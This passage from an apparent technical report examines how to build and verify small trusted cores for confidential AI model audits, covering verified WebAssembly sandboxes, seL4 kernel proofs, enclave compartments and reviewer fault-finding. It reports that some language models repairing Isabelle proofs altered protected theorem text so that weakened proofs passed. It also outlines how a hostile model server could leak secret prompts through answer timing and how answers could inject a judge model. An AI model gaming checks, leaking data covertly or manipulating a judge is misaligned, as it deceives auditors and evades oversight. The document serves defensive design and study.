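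WaVe also has gaps. It relies on the compiler to confine the module, and it loads the compiled module with an unverified system tool. It allows only one thread per module, and another process could change a file after WaVe checks it but before the file is used. WaVe also relies on a trusted operating system. Johnson and colleagues note that runtimes for SGX have a harder task because they must also defend against a hostile one. WaVe therefore fits better in a protected virtual machine than in an SGX enclave, and a verified kernel such as seL4 could further reduce the amount of code that must be trusted without proof.

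It would be wiser to build an audit core using WaVe's method than its program. An April 2025 copy of the project page for PLSysSec's *WaVe* (2021) shows no change to the code after October 2023. The four-function audit interface has no files or network connections, so most of WaVe's policy would be unnecessary. Its memory conditions would cover the copying in `ask` and `read_answer`, and one new rule could require each run to call `report` at most once.

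### Checking the machine code afterwards

VeriWasm, an earlier tool from an overlapping group, avoids trusting the compiler by checking the machine code it produces. In *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), Johnson, Thien and colleagues applied it to the output of Lucet, a WebAssembly compiler then used by the cloud company Fastly.

VeriWasm turns the machine code back into readable instructions and rejects any that Lucet never produces, such as direct calls to the operating system. It then follows the values through each function. For each instruction that reads the module's memory, VeriWasm must establish that one part of the address is the start of that memory and that the others are below 2³². It makes similar checks for the stack, global variables and jumps. A machine-checked proof shows that the method accepts only safe programs.

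This would solve Twine's problem with native code that somebody else compiled in advance. An auditor could compile its secret tests with any supported compiler and send the machine code to the enclave. The core would run the verifier and reject unsafe code, so the developer would not need to trust the auditor or its compiler. UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020), slides about an early version, gives a median checking time of six and a half minutes for Fastly's programs, which is acceptable for a test that will run many times.

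Bosamiya and colleagues report that, despite the proof, VeriWasm missed CVE-2021-32629, a sandbox escape in Lucet and Wasmtime, because its specification treated the signs of some numbers incorrectly. The tool also depends on details of Lucet, and Fastly had moved to Wasmtime by the time of the WaVe paper. The latest release listed on Lib.rs' *VeriWasm* (2021) dates from October 2021, so an audit project would have to adapt the tool to a current compiler.

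### Comparing a fast runtime with a verified one

A project can also test a fast compiler against a slow interpreter that is known to be right. Conrad Watt and colleagues published such an interpreter, WasmRef-Isabelle, in 2023, and used the proof tool Isabelle to show that it follows a formal version of the WebAssembly standard. Wasmtime's developers run randomly generated programs on both Wasmtime and WasmRef-Isabelle and investigate any difference in the results.

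This method can catch wrong answers as well as escapes, but only for programs that somebody tries. The April 2026 advisories show two gaps in Wasmtime's random testing. It had covered valid text passed between modules but not invalid text, which three of the faults involved. It also did not run continuously on 64-bit Arm processors, where both critical faults occurred, although the Bytecode Alliance doesn't know whether more testing there would have found them.

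An audit could run the scorer directly on a verified interpreter. The scorer's execution would then follow the standard without any need for comparison.

### When the code changes and the proof does not

The most relevant recent verification work on a production runtime covers Cranelift's lowering rules, each of which translates an operation into machine instructions. Researchers had formally verified these rules, yet the critical Cranelift fault of April 2026 was in one of them. Wasmtime 32.0.0 introduced the fault, and nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the developers updated the model, the verification tool flagged the same fault that the AI agents had found.

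The method worked, but it had been run on old code. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules. Keeping the verification up to date is easier for an audit, because its core seldom changes and has a known measurement. The parties can require the proof to succeed on the exact source code that produces the measurement *m*, and reject any later version until the proof succeeds on that version too.

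Every approach leaves something to trust. The chip and the operating system must work in every row below.

| System | Trusted specification | Trusted tools and code | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| vWasm | Processor model and theorem | F*, the solver Z3, OCaml, printer, assembler | Host functions |
| rWasm | Rust's rules for safe code | Rust compiler | Host functions |
| WaVe | Safety policy and description of system calls | Prusti and its additions, Rust compiler | WebAssembly compiler, loader |
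| VeriWasm | Definition of safe machine code | Coq (its proof tool), disassembler, the checking program | Host functions |
| WasmRef-Isabelle | Formal WebAssembly standard | Isabelle, compiler for the interpreter | In comparisons, any program not tried |
| Cranelift's verified rules | Meaning of each operation and instruction | Verification tool | Rest of the compiler, host functions |

vWasm and WaVe fit together on paper, since each covers what the other leaves out. Nobody has reported combining them, and whoever did so would have to make sure that both use the same definition of the module's memory.

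### A confined program can still return the wrong score

While developing vWasm, Bosamiya and colleagues generated random programs that checked their own arithmetic, for example by exiting with an error if 2 + 3 was not 5. These programs exposed more than 15 faults that could make the code vWasm produced compute wrong results. None of these faults could break the sandbox, and the sandboxing theorem was true throughout.

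A fault of this kind in an audit could reverse the result of a comparison, so that the scorer counts a harmful answer as harmless. The module would still stay within its memory and call `report` with a valid number, and the hardware would sign the false score.

Proving that a compiler preserves a program's meaning is possible but laborious. Johnson and colleagues cite CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proof alone took six person-years and 100,000 lines. An easier safeguard is possible because WebAssembly programs are almost completely deterministic. The core could record the model's answers, run the scorer on two independent runtimes and withhold the result if the scores differ. However, a hostile scorer would then have two runtimes to attack and would need to escape from only one. The second runtime should therefore have its own enclave, which receives the tests and the recorded answers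 but never the weights.

Even agreement between two runtimes can only confirm that the scorer did what its code specifies. In the Attestable Audits prototype, a verified runtime would have computed the MMLU accuracy correctly under either rule for unreadable answers.

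## The seL4 kernel: what its proofs cover and what they cost

A proof about a WebAssembly sandbox depends on the operating system underneath it working correctly, and an ordinary kernel is far too large to prove correct. seL4's developers made their kernel small enough to prove. It can also serve as a sandbox itself, because its main purpose is to isolate the programs that run on it from one another.

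### A small kernel and its capabilities

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. Much of that code is device drivers, file systems and network protocols, which in Linux run with full control of the machine. A microkernel moves them into ordinary programs and keeps only what needs the processor's privileged mode. seL4, a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, provides threads, separate address spaces, messages between programs, limits on processor time, and little else. If a network driver on seL4 fails, it can harm the programs that depend on it but not the kernel.

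A program on seL4 can affect something outside itself only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an entry in a table that the kernel keeps, and it names one object and what the program may do with it. The object may be a single page of memory or a channel to another program. Suppose a scoring program holds three capabilities:

1. page 812, read only
2. page 813, read and write
3. the channel to the core, send only

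If the scorer tries to write to page 812, the kernel blocks the write. The scorer cannot even request a page that holds weights, because it identifies objects by their position in the table and no entry refers to such a page. WASI's file handles work similarly, but seL4's scheme covers all memory and all communication.

When the system starts, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all free memory, and that program distributes them to others. A program can pass on a capability with the same or fewer rights, and can later revoke it. If the kernel needs memory to serve a program, for example to create a thread, that program must supply it from its own share, so a hostile program cannot use up the others' memory.

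### From the specification to the binary

seL4's developers wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do, in the language of the proof tool Isabelle. They then proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the specification allows. On some processors, a separate set of automatic tools also proves that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does. If Beh(*x*) stands for everything that *x* can do, the two results are

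Beh(C code) ⊆ Beh(specification) and Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(C code),

so the binary also does only what the specification allows. Nobody then has to trust the C compiler, which is far larger than the kernel.

The full proof consists of about 20,000 smaller theorems. Many have the form {*P*} *f* {*Q*}, meaning that if *P* is true before the operation *f* runs, *Q* is true afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one about an operation that swaps two capabilities. If both capabilities are valid and the kernel contains no pointers to missing objects before the swap, it contains none afterwards.

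A kernel can follow a bad specification perfectly, so the developers also proved that the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn other programs' data without permission, and availability means that it cannot interfere with their access to resources. According to Heiser, these properties also hold for the kernel's code.

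seL4's proven security properties hold only if somebody has configured the system correctly. The kernel will let test code overwrite the model server if the test code holds a capability for the server's memory. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that confidentiality holds between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor, rather than between every pair of threads. Developers can use a language called capDL to specify which programs hold which capabilities. In some configurations, a verified program then sets up the system to match that description. An audit should include the capDL file in the core's measurement *m*, and every party should read the file.

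### What the proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what still has to be checked by other means. The kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that run only at startup, and the proofs assume that both are correct. They also assume that the processor works as its manual describes and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly.

Two further assumptions cause trouble for an audit. Devices such as network cards and GPUs can read and write memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs therefore apply only if there are no such devices or if their drivers are known to behave correctly. Many machines have an IOMMU, which limits which memory a device can access, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs take it into account. The second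 assumption concerns timing, because the confidentiality proof covers information that the kernel stores but not what a program can infer from how long an operation takes.

At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, a reviewer would need about eight hours to read the 1,540 unproved lines. The simplest version of the specification has about 3,000 lines, which would take another 15 hours if the reviewer could read formal logic as fast as code, but few can. Reading the 10,000 lines of C instead would take 50 hours, and the reviewer might still miss a fault.

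The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the developers completed the functional-correctness proof in July 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every category of unproved code. The foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two of these defects that also affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer in use. The other defect allowed one virtual machine to corrupt a processor register that another was using. The release also fixed a critical fault that let an attacker run code inside the kernel through the unverified support for virtual machines on x86-64.

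Version 17.0.0 followed within weeks, after Anthropic reported more faults. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, it dealt with unverified configurations and code that the proofs do not cover. This record is strong evidence for the proofs, though it comes from the project itself. It also shows attackers that they should look for faults in the configurations and code outside the proofs.

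Coverage varies with the processor. The table combines the foundation's list of configurations, in a copy from May 2026, with its later announcements.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one development board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Announced in 2021, not listed |
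| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | No | No |

The fast path is a shortcut through the kernel for the most common messages. Heiser (2021) announced the RISC-V verification in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and the foundation's list may be incomplete for RISC-V. All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core.

The last row matters most because Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent both run on x86-64. An audit in one of those enclaves would use a kernel that follows its specification on most paths, but there is no proof that the specification keeps programs apart.

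### Eleven person-years, and the price of a change

According to Heiser, the first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. He and colleagues give about 20 person-years for the project, probably because the 11-year figure leaves out the work on reusable tools. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

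Heiser, whose group at UNSW Sydney created seL4, argues that conventional methods for highly reliable software cost no less than formal verification. But he says that only very widely reused code justifies the effort. An audit core has few users, so its builders should reuse seL4's proofs and write new ones only for the code they add.

Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, according to a study that Heiser cites. By this rule, an audit core with a specification one-fifth as long as seL4's would take 11/25 of a person-year to prove, or about five person-months. This is a crude extrapolation, since the rule doesn't account for the difficulty of the subject. Under the same rule, a specification that becomes 10 per cent longer takes 21 per cent more effort to verify (1.1² = 1.21). Splitting a program into parts that can be verified separately avoids some of this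 extra effort. seL4's own functions depend on each other too closely to be split this way, but programs running on it can be, because the kernel enforces the boundaries between the parts.

seL4's history also gives some idea of what it costs to change verified code.

- **A constant.** One constant, which marks the top of the memory available to programs, has slightly different meanings on different processors. The developers left it alone and added a second constant, because a correction would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs.
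- **A new processor.** Extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm meant covering virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in the hardware when the kernel switches programs. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, writes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that this took new proof techniques.
- **A large feature.** Researchers published a new way of controlling each program's processor time in 2018. Proofcraft finished proving it correct on RISC-V in 2026, and the version for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. The work exposed several faults that testing had missed.

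These cases support the claim that a core should change slowly. They also suggest that the work a change requires depends less on the number of lines than on how many existing theorems rely on the old behaviour. Making a function faster without changing what it does may affect few proofs, whereas changing what a capability means could affect almost all of them. The designers of an audit core should therefore settle its interface and security rules first.

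Even a verified kernel needs updates. The foundation has issued two major versions since July 2026, both with security fixes that it urges users to install. Each version changes the measurement *m*, and much of what changed lies outside the proofs, so the parties to an audit would have had to read those changes themselves, twice in under three months.

### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems may greatly reduce the effort of writing proofs. He et al. built a system that searches for a proof one step at a time. A small language model, trained on existing seL4 proofs, suggests the next steps and Isabelle tries them. Other tools repair steps that fail and discard any approach for which they find a counterexample. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077 (8.2 per cent). When experts worked with the new system,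 it cut their proof-writing effort by 79.8 per cent on average.

That saving applies to proofs of theorems that somebody has already stated. The human team also had to write the specification and work out which theorems would be useful, and the benchmark tests neither task.

In the same paper, the general-purpose models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove the theorem about swapping capabilities, which a human expert can prove in three steps. Newer work suggests that models have since improved. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes Claude Code agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, on RISC-V. The agents write specifications as well as proofs, and the project has reached 1.6 million lines. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's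 agents produced 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for humans to review.

A proof tool checks these millions of lines just as it would check a person's proof, but the parties have to know which theorem it has checked. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) reports 180 runs in which language models tried to repair broken Isabelle proofs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of them the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. A model that may edit the theorem can get a proof accepted by weakening the theorem. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and changed no protected text. The corresponding method with access to the whole file made 31 valid repairs.

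Even a proof of the right theorem can miss a fault that the theorem does not mention. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software together with its proofs, and the proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions. One program derived its encryption keys in the wrong order but met every condition, because none specified the order. A proof would likewise miss the unsigned score in the Attestable Audits pseudocode if the specification mentioned only the two hashes.

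An audit could accept AI-written proofs if people approved the theorem and its definitions and the parties recorded a hash of that text. Each party would then have to run the proof tool itself and have it list any unproved axioms, as the xv6 project does. An agent could also repair the proofs after each change to the core, which would weaken one reason for keeping the core stable. The parties would still have to agree on a new measurement and read any change to the specification.

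### An audit in three compartments

To see how capabilities could divide an audit, suppose an enclave runs seL4 with three programs on it. The first is the model server and the second is the evaluation content. The third is a small gate, which hashes the weights and tests, applies the release rule and asks the chip for a signature. Each program has its own working memory, and the capDL file grants these further rights:

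| Object | Gate | Model server | Evaluation content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | Read and write, until hashed | Read | None |
| Memory for the tests | Read and write, until hashed | None | Read |
| Buffer A | Read and write | None | Read and write |
| Buffer B | Read and write | Read and write | None |
| Signing function and network | Use | None | None |

The gate decrypts and hashes the weights and the tests, then gives up its access to both before the other two programs start.

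1. The evaluation content writes a prompt into buffer A.
2. The gate checks the prompt's length and copies it into buffer B.
3. The model server writes its answer into buffer B, and the gate copies it back to A.
4. After the last prompt, the content writes its score into buffer A, say 514 out of 1,000.
5. The gate checks that the score is a whole number in the permitted range. The chip signs it together with *m*, the two hashes and the requester's random number, and the enclave shuts down.

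Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses described a similar arrangement at the 2026 seL4 summit. It lets a user on one network view and control a display from another, and a small broker is the only program with access to both networks.

seL4's theorems would guarantee that no other route exists between the compartments. They would not limit what travels along the permitted route. The server may read the weights and write to buffer B, and the gate may copy from B to A, so a flow of information from the weights to the tests counts as authorised. Only the gate's own code restricts it, for instance by capping the length of an answer.

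Hostile evaluation content is confined much as it was by the four-function interface. It can produce any score, but that single number carries less than ten bits out of the enclave, and a bug in the scorer could do no more harm than this.

A hostile model server is more dangerous. It could return false answers, and it could leak prompts without any network access by signalling to a host that can see when the machine is busy. If it encoded one bit in each answer by pausing for either a short or a long time beforehand, 500 answers would be enough to leak about 60 characters of a secret prompt. The gate could release answers at fixed intervals, but the host might still notice how long the GPU had been working. Researchers at UNSW are trying to verify "time protection", which would stop programs on seL4 from signalling to each other through timing but would not stop a host from watching the GPU.

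An attacker who takes over the gate could send out both secrets, because the gate holds the decryption keys and the network connection, and could have the chip sign any score. The gate is therefore the most important program to prove correct, or at least to have several experts read carefully. Most components of LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines, and he reports that verifying components of that size with automatic tools looks feasible in early trials. A gate would be longer because it needs encryption code. Its designers could keep the network driver out of it by running the driver as a fourth program that handles only encrypted data.

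The GPU is the hardest part to fit in. Its driver is written for Linux, so the model server would probably have to run inside a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4. LionsOS already reuses Linux drivers this way. A flaw in Linux would then endanger only the server's compartment, provided the IOMMU kept the GPU from accessing the rest of memory. But no seL4 proof covers the IOMMU, and the verified configuration for x86-64 does not support virtual machines.

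### How far verified isolation has reached enclaves

IceCap is the earliest link between seL4 and the systems described so far. Brossard and colleagues built it in 2022 so that Veracruz could run on Arm chips without enclave hardware. IceCap uses seL4 to create enclaves in software. An ordinary Linux system on the same machine controls how much memory and processor time each enclave gets, but has no capability to read that memory. Computation in an IceCap enclave ran about 2.2 per cent slower than in an ordinary Linux process.

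IceCap has about 40,000 lines of trusted code, and the proofs cover only seL4. The services that create and manage enclaves are unverified, although they are written in Rust and kept in separate compartments. Brossard and colleagues wrote that seL4's proofs gave assurance against software attacks, but the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm came four years later. IceCap also depends on Arm's version of the IOMMU. It remained a research prototype with only a placeholder for attestation, so a remote auditor could not have checked what it was running.

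The research institute Fraunhofer AISEC instead puts seL4 inside a hardware enclave, as the operating system of an AMD confidential virtual machine. This is the closest existing project to the three-compartment audit. Alexander Weidinger of the institute reports that the team replaced the usual startup software with a minimal bootloader and was still adding attestation in 2026. Until the security proofs cover x86-64, the main advantage of using seL4 this way is a much smaller operating system.

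Two other research projects verified software that manages or protects enclaves. Komodo is an enclave monitor, and VeriSMo is a security module for AMD confidential virtual machines.

Amazon has gone furthest in deployment. Its Nitro Isolation Engine separates customers' virtual machines from each other and from Amazon's own staff, and AWS says it now runs on all servers with Graviton5 processors. The engine is a small Rust program beneath the rest of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. AWS writes in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each machine can reach. The older hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves the machines, but the engine checks any action that affects one, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*.

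PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a tutorial description, lists functional correctness and isolation among the properties Amazon has proved in Isabelle. AWS puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, while The Mainstream cites the company for a figure of more than 330,000. The difference may reflect later additions. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS will let customers review the engine's code and proofs. This matters because customers who can't check a proof have to trust its author as much as they would if the program were unverified.

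The Attestable Audits prototype relied on Amazon to keep the host out of the enclave, and an engine of this kind could replace part of that trust with a proof. Auditors would still rely on Amazon's hardware, and they would need attestation to show that the verified version was running. The engine separates whole virtual machines, not the programs inside one. An audit could put the model server, the evaluation content and the gate in separate virtual machines, but the parties would then have to attest all three and establish that the first two can communicate only with the gate.

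## Pvote: how well experts find planted faults in a small program

A gate of a few hundred lines is short enough to prove correct, but most audit cores will probably get a careful reading instead. It is hard to measure how much such a reading catches, because nobody can count the faults that reviewers miss. One way to estimate it is to plant a fault and see who finds it. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, did this with Pvote, a 460-line voting-machine program.

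Voting machines and audits have much in common. The ballot changes at every election, the votes are secret, and the candidates have a stake in the result. Yee also kept the part that changes, the ballot, out of the trusted program.

### A ballot supplied as data

The main program of the Diebold AccuVote TS, a touchscreen voting machine, had over 31,000 lines of code, and researchers who examined it in 2004 found many serious errors. Yee, Wagner and colleagues estimated in *Prerendered User Interfaces for Higher-Assurance Electronic Voting* (2006) that about 14,000 of those lines handled user interface tasks such as arranging text and drawing buttons.

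They moved this work to a separate program that runs before the election. It produces a ballot definition, a file that contains finished pictures of the screens and buttons, their positions, and what happens when a voter touches each one. A simplified, invented ballot might contain these entries:

| Screen | Area touched | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Picture of "Ana Ruiz" | Select option 1 |
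| Mayor | Picture of "Next" | Go to the review screen |
| Review | Picture of "Cast" | Record the vote |

The voting machine runs only a short interpreter, which shows the pictures, follows the entries and records the choices. It needs no fonts, layout rules or language-specific code. It records a vote by storing the image of the candidate's name that the voter saw. Officials can translate a ballot by replacing the pictures, and reviewers then have to check only the new pictures.

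The first prototype took fewer than 300 lines of Python. Yee added synchronised sound and a second input device for voters with disabilities, which brought the program to 460 lines (*Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features*, 2007). That is about one sixty-seventh the size of the AccuVote program, but the comparison overstates the difference because Python is more compact than C++, Pvote covers only the voter's side of the machine, and the 460 lines exclude the Python interpreter and the operating system.

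Yee accepted a larger ballot file in several places to keep the interpreter small. For example, the pictures are uncompressed because decompressing them would require more trusted code. He also made the ballot format more flexible than the first elections required, because any later change to the interpreter would invalidate the earlier reviews.

The ballot definition still needs checking. Yee calls its format a "little language", in which the ballot is a program. Only a person can judge whether a screen misleads voters, but a good format reduces the reviewer's work. Suppose a spoken ballot names 20 candidates in four kinds of message. If each combination has its own recording, a reviewer has to listen to 80 clips. If the format joins a recorded name to a recorded phrase, the reviewer needs to hear only 24, and software can check that the ballot reuses them consistently.

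Yee and colleagues distinguish two ways to check a program that should compute *y* = *f*(*x*). Program verification means examining the code once, while result verification means recomputing *f*(*x*) with a different program after every run. Anyone can recount published votes, so the counting software needs no review. The voting machine's software does need review, because nobody else may watch a voter's touches to recompute the vote.

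An audit's scorer falls between these cases. An auditor that has the tests and the model's answers can recompute the score with its own program. The public has neither, so it must rely on a review of the scorer or on someone who has recomputed the score.

### A bug in 100 lines

Yee was especially worried about insiders, such as a programmer who hides a back door in the voting software. To find out whether reviewers would catch one, he and Wagner put a bug into a copy of Pvote. Wagner later rebuilt the altered program and offered it to a mailing list as a puzzle, with a description of the original exercise. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints that description.

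The reviewers knew that one file, `Navigator.py`, contained at least one bug within a 100-line region. They had a document explaining why the authors believed the original program was secure, and they could question the authors as they read. Yee and Wagner warned that they might lie, but promised to answer truthfully any factual question the reviewers could have checked mechanically or from an independent source.

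The bug had to go undetected in the test that election officials usually run, in which they cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Reviewers therefore had to find it by reading and reasoning. An audit core needs the same kind of review, because a dishonest author would make sure it gave the right score on any obvious trial run.

Wagner's puzzle gives away neither the bug nor the number of reviewers who found it, so it supplies no detection rate. A perfect result in so small an exercise would have proved little anyway. If reviewers find all *k* planted bugs, the lowest detection rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level satisfies

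*p*ᵏ = 0.05.

*p* is 5 per cent for one bug, 37 per cent for three and 74 per cent for ten. To show that a review catches at least 95 per cent of such bugs, the reviewers would have to find 59 out of 59. A miss is more informative, because even one proves that a bug can escape experts who know roughly where to look.

The exercise was also easier than a real review in two respects. Real reviewers don't know that a bug exists, let alone which 100 lines contain it. Yee had also written Pvote to be as easy to verify as he could and added the bug afterwards, whereas a dishonest author could design the whole program to hide the bug.

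Still, reviewing 460 lines is at least feasible. In 2007, the security researcher Matt Blaze led a team that had less than two months to examine over 800,000 lines of voting software from another manufacturer, Sequoia. Reading it all once at the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier would take over 4,000 hours. Blaze and the seven colleagues he names would have had about 2,560 hours between them if each had worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks. Reading Pvote once at the same speed takes 2 hours and 18 minutes, so several experts could each read it many times.

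The parties to an audit could repeat the exercise on their own core. The developer and the auditor would each plant bugs in copies, give the copies to the other side's reviewers and count the bugs the reviewers missed. They should do this before publishing the source, because reviewers with the original could find any planted bug by comparing the two versions. Wagner left part of the explanatory document out of his puzzle for this reason.

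### A multiple-choice test as a table

A simple model test can be data in the same way as a ballot. The auditor supplies a table with one row per question and a rule for unreadable replies. In this invented example, every question offers the choices A to D:

| Prompt | Accepted | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | B | B |
| Question 2 | A | C |
| Question 3 | D | I can't help with that. |
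| Question 4 | C | (blank) |

The last column isn't part of the test and only shows what one model might answer. The core contains this interpreter, in which `ask` sends a prompt to the model:

```python
def run_test(test, ask):
    correct = counted = 0
    for item in test["items"]:
        reply = ask(item["prompt"]).strip()
        if reply in item["choices"]:
            counted += 1
            if reply in item["accepted"]:
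                correct += 1
        elif test["unreadable"] == "wrong":
            counted += 1
    return round(1000 * correct / counted)
```

The score should be one out of four, or 250 out of 1,000, if the rule counts unreadable replies as wrong, and one out of two, or 500, if it skips them. Anyone allowed to see the table can tell which rule applies by reading one word, whereas in the Attestable Audits prototype they would have had to read the scoring code.

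But the interpreter has a bug. Suppose the table stores the choices as the text `"ABCD"` and the accepted answer as `"C"`. In Python, the empty text counts as part of every text, so the blank reply to question 4 passes both checks and earns a point. The scores become 500 and 667. A model that answered every question with a blank would get full marks. A trial run with ordinary letters would never reveal this, and the code reads naturally enough that a reviewer might miss it. Requiring the reply to be exactly one character long fixes the bug. The last line has a second bug, because it divides by zero if every reply is unreadable and the rule skips them all.

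Once reviewers have finalized the interpreter, the auditor can change the table of questions every week without adding code for anyone to review. The table cannot open files, read the weights or run forever. A malicious table could exploit only the code that reads it, which is a good reason to choose a very simple file format. The developer therefore needs less sandboxing than it would if the auditor supplied test code.

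The table also lets more people check validity. A biologist who cannot program can still notice a wrong answer in the key. Yee and colleagues similarly wanted non-programmers to review ballots from a printed diagram of all the screens. But an audit gets only part of this benefit, because a ballot is public and the auditor shows its tests to few people.

### Tests that need more than a table

Some longer tests still fit this approach, though others need code or a second model. A Pvote ballot changes screens depending on what the voter touches, and a test could likewise choose its next prompt from a fixed list depending on the model's last reply.

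| Kind of test | What can stay in the table | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses a tool, such as a search engine | Prepared replies to expected requests | The tool itself, if the model may request anything |
| Model writes a program | Inputs and correct outputs for that program | Running the program |
| Second model judges the answers | Instructions to the judge | The judge's reasoning |

In a programming test, the audited model writes the code, so even an honest auditor can unknowingly supply a hostile program. That program needs a sandbox, such as the WebAssembly runtimes described earlier. A judge model's weights are data that the core can hash, but nobody can read them to find out how the judge will score an answer. An answer may even contain text that causes the judge to give it an undeserved high mark.

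Extending the table format to cover such cases with variables, loops and calls to tools would turn it into an ordinary programming language, and its interpreter would be as hard to review as any other. Pvote grew by more than half when Yee added features that real elections need. An audit core would do better to keep a small interpreter for tests that fit in a table and send the rest to a sandbox.

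### Cheaper review and cheaper attacks

AI systems can now do some of the code reading. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes agents that search a program's files, form a hypothesis about a fault, and run code to test it. General coding agents such as Claude Code can do this too. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven language models in 2024 and found them consistently better than the best conventional analysis tools at spotting security defects during code review.

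On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce real vulnerabilities, Claude Code running GLM-5.3 succeeded on 84.5 per cent of the tasks. This is not a detection rate for code review, because the agent knows there is a vulnerability, much as the reviewers of the altered Pvote did, whereas a reviewer of a new core may be looking for one that isn't there.

Measuring a real review takes two kinds of test, and *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) uses both. It tests agents on programs with known faults to measure how many they find, and on current real projects to measure how many of their warnings are false. The tests on real projects cannot give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many faults those projects contain. The AI search of Wasmtime described earlier has the same limitation.

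The parties could measure a miss rate for the core they intend to use by planting new faults in it. Meta's ACH system already plants faults in the company's internal code, but it does so to generate tests that catch them, not to grade reviewers. AI agents also make a large enough sample practical, since few human experts would agree to read 59 altered copies of one program. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and a dishonest author might write code that the usual agents find hard to analyse. Each party should therefore choose its own agent, and an auditor should not rely on a model made by the company it is auditing.

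Attackers can use the same agents. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. The multiplier is an assumption, and the post's author is building his own enclave-based product. Easier attacks do make unnecessary code a greater liability, but how much greater also depends on how much defenders gain from AI.

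A rough calculation shows both effects together, assuming one serious fault per 1,000 lines. Reviewers find and fix some share of the faults, and an attacker then finds some share of the rest.

| Assumed situation | Reviewers find | Attacker finds, of the rest | Expected usable faults in 10,000 lines | In 500 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| AI helps only the attacker | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.125 |
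| AI helps both | 90% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.025 |

With these numbers, much better review doesn't fully offset a tenfold better attacker, so the risk in the larger core doubles. Reducing the core from 10,000 to 500 lines cuts the risk by a factor of twenty in every row. The last row may be too pessimistic, because an attacker with the same agent as the reviewers would mostly find faults the reviewers had already fixed. It would be too optimistic if the attacker had a better agent, or if the reviewers ran their agent once and the attacker tried again a year later with a newer model.

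Reviewers should therefore repeat the AI search whenever a much stronger model appears, even if the core hasn't changed. They should also search the operating system and libraries underneath it with AI. An AI reviewer adds most there, because people can read a 500-line core but will never read the millions of lines it may run on.

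## Limits on what an audit may output: Ryoan and auditor-in-a-TEE

Even a carefully reviewed core has to let a result out of the enclave, and hostile code can hide part of a secret in that result. Neither a sandbox nor the approved-function list that Trask and colleagues used in the Gemini pilot prevents this, so the release rule has to limit how much information a result can carry.

### The confinement problem

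Lampson (1973) described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program passes none of it to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough because, for example, the program can encode data in the amount it charges, and the owner receives a copy of the bill.

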